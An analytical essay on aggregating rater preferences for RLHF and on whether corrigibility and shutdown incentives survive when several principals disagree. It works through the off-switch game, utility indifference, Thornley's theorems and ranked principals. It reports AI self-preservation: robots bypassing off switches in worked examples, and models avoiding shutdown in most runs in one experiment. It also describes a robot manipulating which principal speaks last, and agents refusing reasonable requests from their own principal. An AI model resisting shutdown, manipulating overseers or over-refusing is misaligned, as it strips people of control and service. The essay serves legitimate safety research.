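Gibbard's theorem allows people to have any preferences at all. Better rules are possible under narrower assumptions, and the best known use the median. Suppose five raters give brevity weights of −2, −1, 1, 2 and 5, and the system writes short answers if the combined weight is positive. The average is 1. If the second rater reports −100 instead of −1, the average becomes −18.8 and the answers get longer, as that rater wanted. The median is also 1, but the lie doesn't change it. The second rater could change it only by reporting a weight above 1, which would still produce short answers.

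Kleine Buening and colleagues build a training method on this idea. They estimate each rater's feature weights separately, take the median for each feature, and choose the policy that does best under a pessimistic reading of the remaining uncertainty. With d features, k raters and n comparisons per rater, nobody can gain more from lying than an amount on the order of √(d/n), multiplied by a factor that is smaller when the comparisons cover the possible policies well. Some incentive remains because estimation errors can push a median across zero. The loss of average welfare is at most on the order of

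√(d/k) + k · √(d/n),

with a similar coverage factor on the second term. Doubling the number of raters therefore requires four times as many comparisons from each of them to keep the second term constant.

This result assumes that training can raise or lower each feature without affecting the others. That is doubtful for language models, since more detailed answers also tend to be longer. The proof also relies on the median approaching the average as the number of raters grows, which holds for symmetric preferences but not lopsided ones. In the 60/40 population, the median person prefers X by 1 unit however many people we ask, although Y is better by 3.4 units on average.

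Wojtowicz and colleagues restrict preferences differently, by modelling each person's welfare as a sum over many choices between two options. Settling each choice by its own vote is then strategyproof, provided that extra votes for an option never hurt it. This result covers pooled RLHF under the conditions that make it equivalent to random dictatorship. It is consistent with the colour example, where a false vote on red against green can help blue because the system has to pick one winner from three options. When welfare adds up over separate pairwise choices, the same false vote only makes the liar worse off.

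*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes a method under which groups can still gain by misreporting, but only up to a limit in equilibrium.

### Payments and checks

Payments are another way around Gibbard's theorem. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes proposals to adapt the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, in which people pay for the losses their reports impose on others. In the example with Ann and Ben, Ann's lie raises her value from 0.5 to 0.75 but lowers Ben's by 0.5. If she has to pay 0.5 for that loss, she ends up with 0.25, so she does better by reporting honestly. Kleine Buening and colleagues object that such payments are often impractical.

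If raters disagree about facts, a developer may be able to check their answers later. Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, study workers who report on matters such as traffic congestion and may exaggerate to gain influence. The platform later compares their reports with road sensor data and gives more weight to accurate workers. Hao and Duan prove that workers then do best by reporting honestly, and that the platform's total loss compared with following the most accurate worker grows only as the square root of the number of rounds. Under a median rule, the loss can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, because the rule doesn't give more weight to workers who have been accurate. This method does not extend to differences in values, because no sensor can measure whether someone really prefers blunt advice.

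### Do real raters misreport?

People change their behaviour when they know an AI system will learn from it. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five experiments with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and both get nothing if the other player rejects the offer. Each experiment had roughly 200 to 300 participants and payouts of $1 to $6, according to WashU Arts & Sciences' *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. Participants who were told they were training an AI gave up money to teach it to make fair offers, even when they would not benefit from the training.

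This is not quite lying, since the participants may have sincerely wanted a fair AI. But an algorithm that inferred their preferences directly from their choices would underestimate how much they care about money.

*Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024) reports that nearly half of the participants in a music-player experiment said they adapt their behaviour to recommendation algorithms in real life. Some ignore things they like so the algorithm will not show them too many similar ones. These users are mostly correcting an algorithm that misreads them, which even a single principal might do.

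Hao and Duan also cite evidence that many workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, lie about their background or experience to qualify for better-paid work. None of these studies found paid raters misreporting their preferences to steer a commercial chatbot. A rater who supplies a tiny share of the data has little influence and so little reason to try, though an organised group would have more of both.

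### Shared interests and raters with no stake

Raters can have reason to report honestly even if they don't want exactly the same things. A rater gains nothing by lying if the compromise based on honest reports is already their favourite outcome. In one of Fickinger and colleagues' simulations, a demonstrator gave three features weights of 0.9, 1 and 0. Honesty was this demonstrator's best strategy when the other demonstrator cared only about the first feature, but not when the other cared only about the third.

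A developer could also hire raters who don't care what the system does. They would have no reason to mislead the developer, but little reason to be careful unless somebody checks their work. Kleine Buening and colleagues instead assume that the raters are representative of the people whose preferences the system should follow. A developer who recruits such raters to learn what the public wants gives them a reason to exaggerate, because they have a stake in the result. Removing any personal benefit may not prevent this, since the participants in the ultimatum game tried to influence the AI anyway.

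## Does the incentive to accept shutdown survive when principals disagree?

A robot that learns from people can treat a press of its off switch as evidence of the person's judgement. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) used this idea to study when a robot has reason to be corrigible, which means accepting correction and shutdown without resisting them or steering the overseer's decision. A robot with a fixed goal usually has a reason to disable its off switch, because it can't reach the goal once it is off. But a robot that works for a person's good, and is unsure what that good is, can do better by leaving the switch alone. The paper's proof of this assumes that the person at the switch is also the person whose good the robot pursues.

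### One human at the switch

In the off-switch game, the robot is considering a single action. The action is worth U to the human, and switching the robot off is worth 0. The human knows U, while the robot knows only how likely each value is. The robot has three options:

- It can act at once and bypass the switch, which is worth E[U] on average.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off.

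A rational human allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so waiting is worth E[ max(U, 0) ]. Since max(U, 0) is never smaller than U or 0,

E[ max(U, 0) ] ≥ max( E[U], 0 ).

Waiting is therefore never worse than the other two options, however confident the robot is. It is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be positive or negative. Suppose U is +2 with probability 0.6 and −1 with probability 0.4. Acting is worth 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.8. Waiting avoids the bad case and is worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2.

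The robot gains from waiting only because the human's decision depends on U. If the switch were instead triggered at random with a fixed probability, regardless of U, waiting would be worth a fraction of E[U]. The robot would then do at least as well by acting if E[U] is positive, or by switching itself off if it isn't.

### Mistakes at the switch

If the human makes the wrong decision with probability e, waiting in this example is worth

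0.6 × 2 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 1 × e = 1.2 − 1.6e.

Deferring to the human beats acting until e reaches 25%. Above that rate, a robot acting in the human's interest should bypass the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to offer the toddler a big red off switch.

People may make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Suppose the human allows the action with probability σ(U/λ), where a larger λ means more erratic choices, and the robot's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, prove that waiting is then best exactly when

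|m| ≤ s² / (2λ).

A robot with m = 1 and s = 2 waits if λ is at most 2. When λ is 2, the human would wrongly stop an action worth 2 about 27% of the time.

A confident robot will defer only if the human makes far fewer mistakes. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) describes an assistant deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for its user. It thinks the booking's value to the user is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking without asking has an expected value of 40, and asking first has an expected value of 40.5 if the user's answers are never misleading. If more than about 1.2% of answers are misleading, the assistant does better to book without asking. At any rate above zero, a sufficiently confident robot won't wait for an answer. Neth also notes that the theorem assumes the robot maximises expected utility. A robot that gives extra weight to the worst case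 may prefer not to learn what the user wants.

So mistakes weaken the guarantee, but if they are random, more opinions can restore it. If three people with the same values are each independently wrong 30% of the time, their majority is wrong 21.6% of the time, which is below the 25% limit in the first example.

### Two people and one switch

Now suppose that a robot tends the gardens of two neighbours, Ann and Ben, and maximises the sum of their utilities. It is considering whether to fell a tree on the boundary, and doesn't know what this would be worth to them:

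| Probability | Ann | Ben | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −1 | +3 | +2 |
| 0.4 | +1 | −1 | 0 |

Felling the tree at once is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 0 = 1.2. Suppose Ann holds the switch and is perfectly rational, so she knows exactly what she wants and never errs. She stops the robot in the first case, which yields 0, and lets it go ahead in the second, where the sum is also 0. Waiting for her is therefore worth 0, and the robot does better to disable the switch, even though it is uncertain which case holds and Ann is rational.

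Asking Ann three times would not help, because she would give the same answer each time. Her answer carries information, but she says no in exactly the case where felling the tree does the most total good. Neth points out that waiting for permission differs from learning, because a robot that waits has to obey the answer. If this robot could hear Ann's answer and then decide for itself, it would fell the tree when she said no.

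The result depends on who can stop the robot. In the last column below, Ben loses 2 instead of 1 in the second case, so the sums are +2 and −1, as in the example with one human.

| Who can stop the robot | Expected sum | Expected sum if Ben may lose 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (it acts at once) | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Ann alone | 0 | −0.4 |
| Ben alone | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Either of them | 0 | 0 |
| Only both together | 1.2 | 0.8 |
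| A panel that judges the sum | 1.2 | 1.2 |

Ben's switch works as well as the panel's here, but only because he never objects when the sum is positive. If felling the tree were worth +3 to Ann and −1 to Ben, he would stop the robot even though the sum is positive. When either neighbour can stop the robot, one of them always does, so the robot never acts and has a reason to bypass them. When both must agree to stop it, they never do, so the robot has no reason to disable the switch, but the switch doesn't protect anyone from the bad case.

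### What the switch has to track

Let V be the robot's objective, such as the sum of several people's utilities, and let q be the probability that whoever controls the switch allows the action. Both depend on facts that the robot is unsure about. Waiting is worth E[ qV ], so

value of waiting − value of acting = −E[ (1 − q) · V ],
value of waiting − value of switching off = E[ qV ].

Waiting is best when neither difference is negative, so V must average zero or less when people stop the robot and zero or more when they let it continue. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive the same condition for one human, with U in place of V.

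The original theorem is stronger than this because it holds whatever the robot believes. For the same guarantee to hold with several people, the switch rule must allow the action whenever V is positive and stop it whenever V is negative. If the rule might get this wrong in any situation, a robot that is certain it is in that situation will prefer not to wait.

Partial disagreement can leave the incentive in place. Suppose the robot thinks that an action's value to Ann is normally distributed with mean 0, that its value to Ben has mean m, with m positive, and that both have a standard deviation of 1. If ρ is the correlation between the two values, we can work out that the robot waits for Ann as long as

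m ≤ 0.80 × (1 + ρ).

If their interests are unrelated, the robot waits as long as m is at most 0.80. At a correlation of −0.5 the limit falls to 0.40, and if their interests are exactly opposed, the robot never waits.

A majority vote can fail as badly as Ann's switch. In the earlier 60/40 population, it would always stop a change from X to Y, although the change would raise average utility, so a robot that maximised the average would have a reason to bypass the vote. But giving every person a veto would suit a robot that maximised the minimum, because the veto would stop the robot exactly when the worst-off person would lose.

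The panel that judges the sum depends on honest reports of how much each person gains or loses. If Ann reported a loss of 4 instead of 1, the panel would stop the robot in the first case. A robot that expected this would again do better to bypass the switch.

People want an off switch partly in case the designers gave the robot the wrong objective. This robot adds up utilities, and it bypasses Ann because her switch would raise her own expected utility from −0.2 to 0.4 but lower Ben's by more, from 1.4 to −0.4. One could argue that the robot is right, but adding up utilities may itself have been the designers' mistake, and a robot that is sure of its objective would bypass the switch even then.

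### Which extensions involve several humans?

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mentioned a second human as one complication for future work. Their paper does consider a designer who sells the robot to an unknown customer and knows from market research how customers' values vary. But each robot serves a single customer, so this variety only makes the robot uncertain about one person's utility.

Later papers have mostly relaxed other assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) allows the robot to have any beliefs and the human to make any pattern of mistakes. It represents an irrational human as a rational one who sometimes maximises the opposite of their own utility. The robot's choice then depends on only five numbers: the probability that the action is good, its average value when good and when bad, and the human's chance of deciding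 correctly in each case. The robot does better by waiting than by acting when the losses the human would prevent outweigh the gains the human would block.

This model has only one human, but its formula also covers Ann if we measure her decisions against the sum. In the version where Ben may lose 2, by that standard she decides wrongly every time, and the formula gives −0.4, as in the table. The robot's calculation is the same whether Ann is mistaken or wants something different.

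Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, study a single rational human who shares the assistant's goal but not its information. The assistant has some code for deleting files. The human knows which version of the operating system is running, and the assistant knows which version the code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0:

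| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the human's best policy is to allow the code only on version 2.0, and the average payoff is 1. The average payoff rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs legacy code at once and waits only for modern code. With legacy code, the human's rule has the same fault as Ann's switch, because it stops the code on the system where it works and allows it on the system where it fails.

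Here communication can solve the problem. If the assistant can tell the human which code it has, the pair average 2, and the assistant can always wait. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that an assistant can always wait if the human knows everything the assistant knows. But giving the human only some of the missing information can make the assistant less willing to wait. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant always waits when the human knows only the first digit of the version number, but stops waiting for one type of code when the human knows the full number. A limited channel from the assistant to the human can have the same effect. Overseers who share values but disagree about facts might therefore restore the incentive by pooling everything they know, though pooling only some of it could weaken the incentive further.

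The closest treatment of conflicting values is *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025). The paper gives a single human several competing utilities, and ranks one option above another only if the first dominates the second by the relevant standard. It proves that, for a robot facing a rational human, waiting is never dominated. This doesn't prove that waiting is best, because the robot has no basis for choosing between incomparable options. In the tree example, acting is better for Ben and waiting for Ann's permission is better for Ann, so neither option dominates.

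*On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) studies two AI agents that can each ask one human for guidance. For some beliefs, an agent becomes more willing to ask as the human becomes less rational. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) extends the game to many steps, again with one human overseer.

Agrawal and colleagues come closer to a conflict between principals in an example about two nations, each with its own AI system for responding to cyber threats. The payoffs to the first and second nation are:

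| First system \ second system | Acts | Waits |
|---|---|---|
| Acts | 3, 3 | 4, 2 |
| Waits | 2, 4 | 6, 6 |

If the other system is off, waiting is worth 5 and acting is worth 4, so each system would wait for its own government. If both are on, each should do what it expects the other to do. Both can therefore end up acting without permission, even though both nations would prefer that they wait. Here each government controls its own system, so the conflict is between systems, whereas Ann and Ben disagree over a single robot. The paper's general analysis returns to one human, who shares a single payoff with all the agents.

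### Does the incentive fade as the robot learns?

Even with a single human, the advantage of waiting shrinks as the robot becomes more certain. In the first example, let p be the robot's probability that the action is worth +2 and not −1:

| p | Advantage of waiting | Human error rate at which acting becomes better |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 25% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 5.3% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.5% |

*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) adds that the theorem assumes a single round and no penalty for asking for advice. At p = 0.99, the robot would stop asking if doing so reduced its payoff by just over 0.01. In a longer game, a robot that accepts shutdown also gives up all its later chances to learn and act.

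Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a more serious problem, which is that a robot with other ways to learn about the human's values may do better to disable the switch, learn what it can and then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) therefore treats the robot's sources of information as a separate condition for deference, alongside well-calibrated uncertainty and a sufficiently rational human.

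Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) call this the problem of fully updated deference. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) reports an exchange about it between Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI and Stuart Russell, a co-author of *The Off-Switch Game*. Yudkowsky argues that a robot can foresee when it will have learned all it can, and will protect itself now so that it can act on what it learns. If the designers gave it a faulty rule for interpreting the evidence, it will still be wrong then and will have no reason to accept correction.

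Russell replies that a robot becomes certain of a terrible objective only if its designers gave the true one a probability of zero. If they start it with a broader range of possible objectives, it will act cautiously, ask permission and keep observing. But unless observing is certain to be harmless, the human might want to stop that too, so the argument for waiting also applies to staying switched on to observe. Yudkowsky answers that every learning rule anyone can currently state would end up far from human values. He adds that even a perfect rule would produce a robot that does good on its own authority, and people still couldn't correct it.

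Russell's reply is somewhat convincing when there is only one human. A robot that has learned the human's true utility will do what a rational and equally informed human wants, so the human has no reason to stop it. *Astral Codex Ten* sets aside the fact that there is more than one human, and the reply is much weaker with two. If the gardening robot learns for certain that felling the tree would lower Ann's utility by 1 and raise Ben's by 3, it has nothing left to learn and has made no mistake about either of them, but Ann still wants to stop it from felling the tree.

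The robot may always be uncertain how to compare Ann's units with Ben's, since people's behaviour cannot settle the question, but this uncertainty gives it a reason to wait only if the person at the switch can resolve it. Suppose the robot thinks that Ann's utilities should count either once or four times, with equal probability. Felling the tree at once is then worth 0.9 on average, and waiting for Ann is worth 0.6. She makes the same decision whichever weight is right, so the robot cannot learn from it how much weight to give her.

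Designers could make the robot less certain than the evidence warrants. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, extra uncertainty strengthened the robot's incentive to wait but made it less useful, especially when it had many actions to choose from. With too little uncertainty, the robot may not wait at all. In 1,000 simulations by Benavoli and colleagues, a robot that learned from 30 noisy comparisons never waited if it kept only its single best estimate of the human's utility.

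*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) assumes that the first version of an advanced system will probably contain errors, and calls for systems that accept redirection despite them. MIRI's *New paper*, which announced this work, suggests looking for guarantees that require only one small, verified module to be correct, rather than a whole prior or reward model. Such a guarantee would not have to depend on the robot's uncertainty about what people want.

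## Can a system be correctable without settling whose preferences count?

In the off-switch game, a robot accepts shutdown because the person at the switch knows something about the good that the robot is pursuing. Other researchers try to build acceptance of shutdown into a system's design, so that it doesn't depend on what the system believes about anyone's values. Disagreement among overseers can still weaken a guarantee that concerns only a button, and it doesn't necessarily defeat one that mentions human benefit.

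### Indifference to the button

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined someone with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI system at the first sign of defection. The system could respond by taking control of the detonator or the person, so Armstrong proposed making it indifferent to the detonation.

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, study this idea in a small model. The system takes an action a, the programmers press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the system then takes a final action. One utility function, U_N, describes its normal work, and another, U_S, rewards shutting down. If a press simply replaced U_N with U_S, the system would steer towards whichever was worth more. It would block the button if shutdown paid too little, and might misbehave on purpose to get shut down if shutdown paid too much. The remedy is a compensating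 payment, f(a):

U = U_N if nobody presses the button,
U = U_S + f(a) if somebody does, where
f(a) = E[ U_N | no press, a ] − E[ U_S | press, a ].

If carrying on is worth 10 on average and shutting down is worth 1, a press brings a payment of 9.

Soares and colleagues prove that once the button is pressed, the system does whatever U_S rewards, so it shuts down. Until then, it chooses the action that would be best if nobody were going to press the button. It therefore never gives up normal utility merely to make a press more or less likely. But it also won't give up any to ensure that the machines it builds obey the button, and ensuring this was one of the paper's five conditions for a solution. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) presents a method that meets the other four conditions for any goal, with an extension for this one.

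The programmers in the model share one utility function, but the proofs don't use this. They require only a set of observations, called Press, that count as pressing the button. With two overseers, there are four possible observations: neither presses, only Ann presses, only Ben presses, or both press. A designer who wants either overseer to be able to stop the system puts the last three in Press, and a designer who wants to require agreement puts in only the last. The proofs work for both designs, so the guarantee holds even when the overseers disagree, but the choice of Press decides who can stop the system.

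A system that is indifferent to whether someone presses the button can still care who holds it. Suppose a project is equally likely to go well, which is worth 10 by U_N, or badly, which is worth 0. Ann would stop it if it went badly. Ben, who dislikes the project, would stop it if it went well. The system values each arrangement by the average of U_N over the cases in which nobody presses:

| Who holds the button | Cases with no press | Value to the system |
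|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Both | 5 |
| Ann | The project goes well | 10 |
| Ben | The project goes badly | 0 |

So the system would give up as much as 10 units to put Ann at the button instead of Ben. Soares and colleagues had already found the flaw that causes this, with a single button. They describe a system that gains 10 if a coin lands heads and builds a small arm to press its own button if the coin lands tails.

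*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) analyses causal indifference, a later version by Taylor that removes this incentive. The system evaluates each plan twice, once as if an outside force had set the button to "pressed" and once as if it had set it to "not pressed", whatever else happens. In the "not pressed" case, the project is worth 5 no matter who holds the button. The system also prepares for shutdown in the "pressed" case, so it has a reason to build machines that obey. It still has no reason to keep its overseers informed, and the model still contains only one instruction.

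### Indifference to the length of a life

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proves three theorems about why it is difficult to design for shutdown. They apply to a wider class of agents than expected-utility maximisers. In the first theorem, an agent can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one. Under six conditions, such as transitive preferences and indifference to manipulating the button for its own sake, an agent that prefers to keep running will try to prevent a press, and one that prefers to be shut down will try to cause it.

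The second theorem shows that useful agents will usually have such a preference. For example, an agent might be able to discover between 0 and 5 facts in either a short life or a long one, and always prefer more facts when the lives are the same length. There are 36 ways to pair a short life with a long one. If the agent's preferences are complete, meaning that it either prefers one of any two options or is exactly indifferent between them, it can lack a preference between the short life and the long one in at most 6 of these pairs.

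According to the third theorem, patient agents will make sacrifices to control the button. For example, an agent that would rather find 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today will in some cases give up the 50 facts to avoid being shut down tomorrow.

Thornley notes in passing that the paper assumes all humans want the same things, calls this false, and sets the matter aside. The theorems don't need this assumption, because they concern only the agent's preferences and represent humans as a probability that the button will be pressed. The assumption does matter for the paper's goal of an agent that shuts down "when we want it to", because that goal is undefined if Ann wants the agent to shut down and Ben doesn't.

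Thornley proposes avoiding the problem by giving the agent incomplete preferences. The agent would have preferences only between lives of the same length, and would choose at random between lives of different lengths. It would then act roughly as though it were certain that it couldn't affect the chance of shutdown at any moment. The proposal doesn't address who holds the button. If the agent judges the long lives by their average value, it may still favour Ann over Ben in the project example, because the project goes well in the long lives where she holds the button.

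The proposal also has a drawback. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes a simple game in which agents collect coins. The game lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses a button that delays shutdown. An ordinary agent presses it to collect more coins. An agent trained by Thornley's method presses it only about half the time, however many extra coins the longer game offers.

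Thorstad doubts that such measures are necessary, because a request to shut down can change what an agent prefers. A dog may want to eat something disgusting but prefer to drop it once its owner says so. A request is also evidence that carrying on would be dangerous. But this reply again raises the question of whose requests count. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 1% chance that its plan would be catastrophic, and that Ann and Ben each judge such plans correctly 90% of the time. If Ann asks it to stop, its estimate rises to about 8%. If Ben then independently tells it to carry on, its estimate falls back to 1%. And if Ann and Ben agree about the risk but disagree about whether it is worth taking, an agent that respects human preferences has to go against one of them.

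### Obedience ranked above the task

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, splits the system's utility into five components, in order of priority:

1. Deference, which rewards waiting for a human's approval.
2. Keeping the off switch working.
3. Making only true statements.
4. Avoiding effects that are hard to reverse.
5. The task itself.

The system maximises a weighted sum of the components, with weights far enough apart that a lower component can never outweigh deference. Suppose task payoffs lie between −1 and 1, and the weights are 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1. Waiting scores +1 for deference and acting without approval scores −1, a difference of 20 points once multiplied by deference's weight of 10. Honesty, low impact and the task can together offset at most 19 points.

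Nayebi proves that, in a single round, every optimal policy waits for approval whenever it can, leaves the off switch working, tells the truth and minimizes irreversible effects, and pursues the task only after meeting these requirements. Unlike the guarantee in the off-switch game, this result holds regardless of what the human knows or how erratically the human decides. A second theorem covers many rounds and systems that create copies of themselves. If the trained components have small errors, the probability of a violation stays within a bound that grows with those errors.

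The human in this construction gives one reply, on or off. The first four components are defined without reference to anyone's values, so the guarantee of deference holds with any number of overseers, as long as some rule combines their replies into one.

Nayebi separately proves that a corrigible system can be harmful and that a beneficial system can be incorrigible. To show that the five components also benefit the human, Nayebi has to assume that the overseer switches the system off whenever the task would do more harm than good. This assumption comes from Carey and Everitt.

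### Shutdown that benefits someone

Carey and Everitt call a system shutdown instructable if three conditions hold:

- **Obedience:** if the human asks the system to shut down, it does so with certainty, along with any other systems it has created.
- **Vigilance:** the human asks for shutdown whenever, given what they know, carrying on would be worse for them than stopping. They may also ask at other times.
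- **Caution:** shutting the system down is worth at least 0 to the human on average, where 0 is an acceptable outcome.

Caution prevents a system from avoiding shutdown by making itself indispensable. Under these conditions, the human's expected utility is at least 0. The proof considers two cases. If continuing would be worse than stopping, the human asks for shutdown and the system complies. Otherwise, continuing is at least as good as stopping. The human therefore does at least as well overall as if the system were always off, which caution ensures is acceptable.

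The definition of obedience doesn't depend on anyone's values, but the definitions of vigilance and caution do, and Carey and Everitt stress that a system is shutdown instructable only relative to a particular human. In the earlier example of the gardening robot and the boundary tree, when only Ann can stop the robot, the expected utility is 0.4 for her and −0.4 for Ben, so the guarantee holds for her but not for him.

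We can extend the guarantee to both Ann and Ben by letting either of them stop the robot. The robot then shuts down whenever carrying on would be worse for Ann, and likewise for Ben, so the proof holds for each of them separately, without adding up or comparing their utilities. A guarantee about human benefit can therefore survive conflicting values in a weaker form, which is that nobody does worse than with the system off. Shutdown must also be acceptable to each person, and the more people have a veto, the less the system will do. In the garden, the robot never fells the tree because one neighbour always objects.

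### Ann says stop and Ben says go

Suppose the robot has asked permission to fell the tree, and felling it would in fact leave Ann worse off by 1 and Ben better off by 3. Ann tells the robot to stop. A minute later, before the robot has done anything, Ben tells it to go ahead.

Nayebi's robot waits for approval, keeps its switch working and says nothing false. But the model gives it one reply, and it has received two. Four rules for combining them would all satisfy the theorem:

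| Rule | What happens to the tree | Who can always stop the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Either can stop the robot | It stands | Ann and Ben |
| The latest order wins | It falls | Whoever speaks last |
| Ann outranks Ben | It stands | Ann |
| Both must agree to stop it | It falls | Neither alone |

Carey and Everitt's conditions are more restrictive. Under them, obedience covers only requests to stop, so a robot that owes obedience to both neighbours must stop when Ann asks, even if Ben tells it to continue. Only the first rule in the table meets this condition. The third rule also meets it if the robot owes obedience to Ann alone, but then Ben has no protection.

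The answer is less satisfactory if stopping does harm. Suppose the robot has already cut halfway through the trunk when Ann tells it to stop, and the tree is leaning over Ben's house. Shutdown is now worth −5 to Ben, so caution fails, and letting either of them stop the robot no longer protects him. Carey and Everitt give the similar example of a system in charge of an electricity network. They suggest that a system should ideally hand control back responsibly when it shuts down, but someone still has to decide who receives that control.

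The robot may also be able to influence which neighbour prevails. If the latest order wins and the robot's task is to maximise the sum of their utilities, it gains by ensuring that Ben speaks last. It could truthfully tell him that Ann has just stopped it, and let Ann find out about his reply later. Nayebi's honesty component penalises false statements, but not choosing which true statements to make or whom to tell first. Shutdown instructability rules out deception that would stop a person from pressing the button when they should. But Carey and Everitt acknowledge that it allows a system to change a person's mood or preferences, so the robot could try to persuade Ann that she never liked the tree.

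### A team as one person at different times

Max Harms, an AI safety researcher, has proposed making corrigibility an advanced system's only goal. The system would treat itself as a possibly flawed tool and focus on helping its principal find and fix the flaws. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (2025) gives the example of an agent whose principal is tired of hearing about trivial things, such as a closed refrigerator door. The agent suspects that going quiet might leave the principal with less control than they want. It asks for a few minutes to find out how quiet it should be, but the principal is busy, so it leaves them alone for half an hour before they work it out together.

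The case for this strategy is informal. Corrigibility is probably simpler than the whole of human values, so training may come closer to it. A mostly corrigible agent should also help its principal make it more corrigible. But this assumes that the people who make up the principal agree on what counts as a flaw. If Ann thinks the agent's deference to Ben is a flaw, and Ben thinks the same of its deference to Ann, each will undo the other's corrections. Ordinary users don't cause this problem, because under Harms's proposal they aren't part of the principal, and the agent helps them only as the principal has instructed.

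One argument that a team could serve as the principal is that even a single person gives conflicting orders. Someone might ask for a clean house on Monday and a cooked dinner on Tuesday, and then cancel the dinner. An agent needs some way to combine these orders. It can't obey only the principal of the present moment, because every order takes time to arrive. For one person, a natural rule is that a later order replaces any earlier one it contradicts.

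Applied directly to a team, this rule lets whoever votes last decide the outcome. If five people vote in turn and the first four choose A but the last chooses B, B wins. If they vote in the reverse order, A wins. The obvious fix is to treat the whole vote as a single moment, decide it by majority, and let the team's later decisions replace its earlier ones.

The analogy holds this far, since both cases need a rule for combining orders. But the reasons to trust a person's later order over their earlier one don't apply when the later order comes from someone else. Someone who cancels dinner has usually learned something or changed their mind, and nobody still wants the dinner. When Ben countermands Ann, she hasn't changed her mind. An agent unsure whether a person's Monday order still applies can ask that person, but asking Ann and Ben only produces the same two answers. Ann and Ben also have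 a reason to compete to give the last order.

Some people have lasting conflicts among their own preferences. A smoker might tell a robot on Monday to hide the cigarettes and on Tuesday to bring them back, and it isn't obvious that the robot should follow Tuesday's order. Such a person is harder to serve because they resemble a team, but serving an actual team is still just as hard.

The repair also requires deciding when a vote begins and ends. An agent that chooses when to ask could influence the result by asking while Ann is away. An emergency stop can't wait for a vote, so a team would need a separate rule for it, such as letting any member stop the agent until the team has voted.

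### Ranked principals

Developers of commercial models have to answer these questions, and they mostly do it by ranking principals. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models distinguishes three kinds of principal: Anthropic, the operators who build products on Claude, and the users. Claude is meant to trust them in roughly that order. The order isn't strict, because operators can limit what Claude does for users but can't turn it against them. If principals disagree about safety, Anthropic's official decision-making processes have the final say. The 2025 text of OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for how its models should behave, sets out a similar chain of command, with OpenAI's rules first, then developers' instructions, then users' instructions.

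Ranking orders clearly can make a large difference to what models do. Thorstad describes an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which 13 models worked through a list of maths problems and learned partway that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The original prompt didn't specify whether finishing the task or accepting shutdown came first, and three of the models (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When the user told them to comply with shutdown requests, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the instruction put shutdown above every other order. One user gave all the instructions, though, so the experiment can't show what happens when two people with authority disagree.

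*Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) tests an agent's loyalty when it acts for one person against another, such as for the seller of a used car against the buyer. Nine of 13 models failed in fewer than 20% of cases, while three failed in more than half, mostly by refusing reasonable requests from their own principal. This test also involves only one principal, because the agent has no duty to obey the buyer.

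A ranking settles conflicts between levels, such as a user asking for something an operator has forbidden, but it doesn't determine whom to follow if Ann and Ben are both users. Under the Model Spec, a later instruction overrides a conflicting earlier one at the same level. This makes sense when one user changes their mind, but read literally, it would let Ben cancel Ann's order to stop just by speaking after her. Under Anthropic's constitution, the operator can specify how much authority each user has and over what, so that one might control a project's design and another its budget. This works if the operator has foreseen the conflict and the two areas don't overlap. Claude is also meant to examine requests to loosen its restrictions more closely than requests to be careful, which tends to favor the rule that either person can stop the system.

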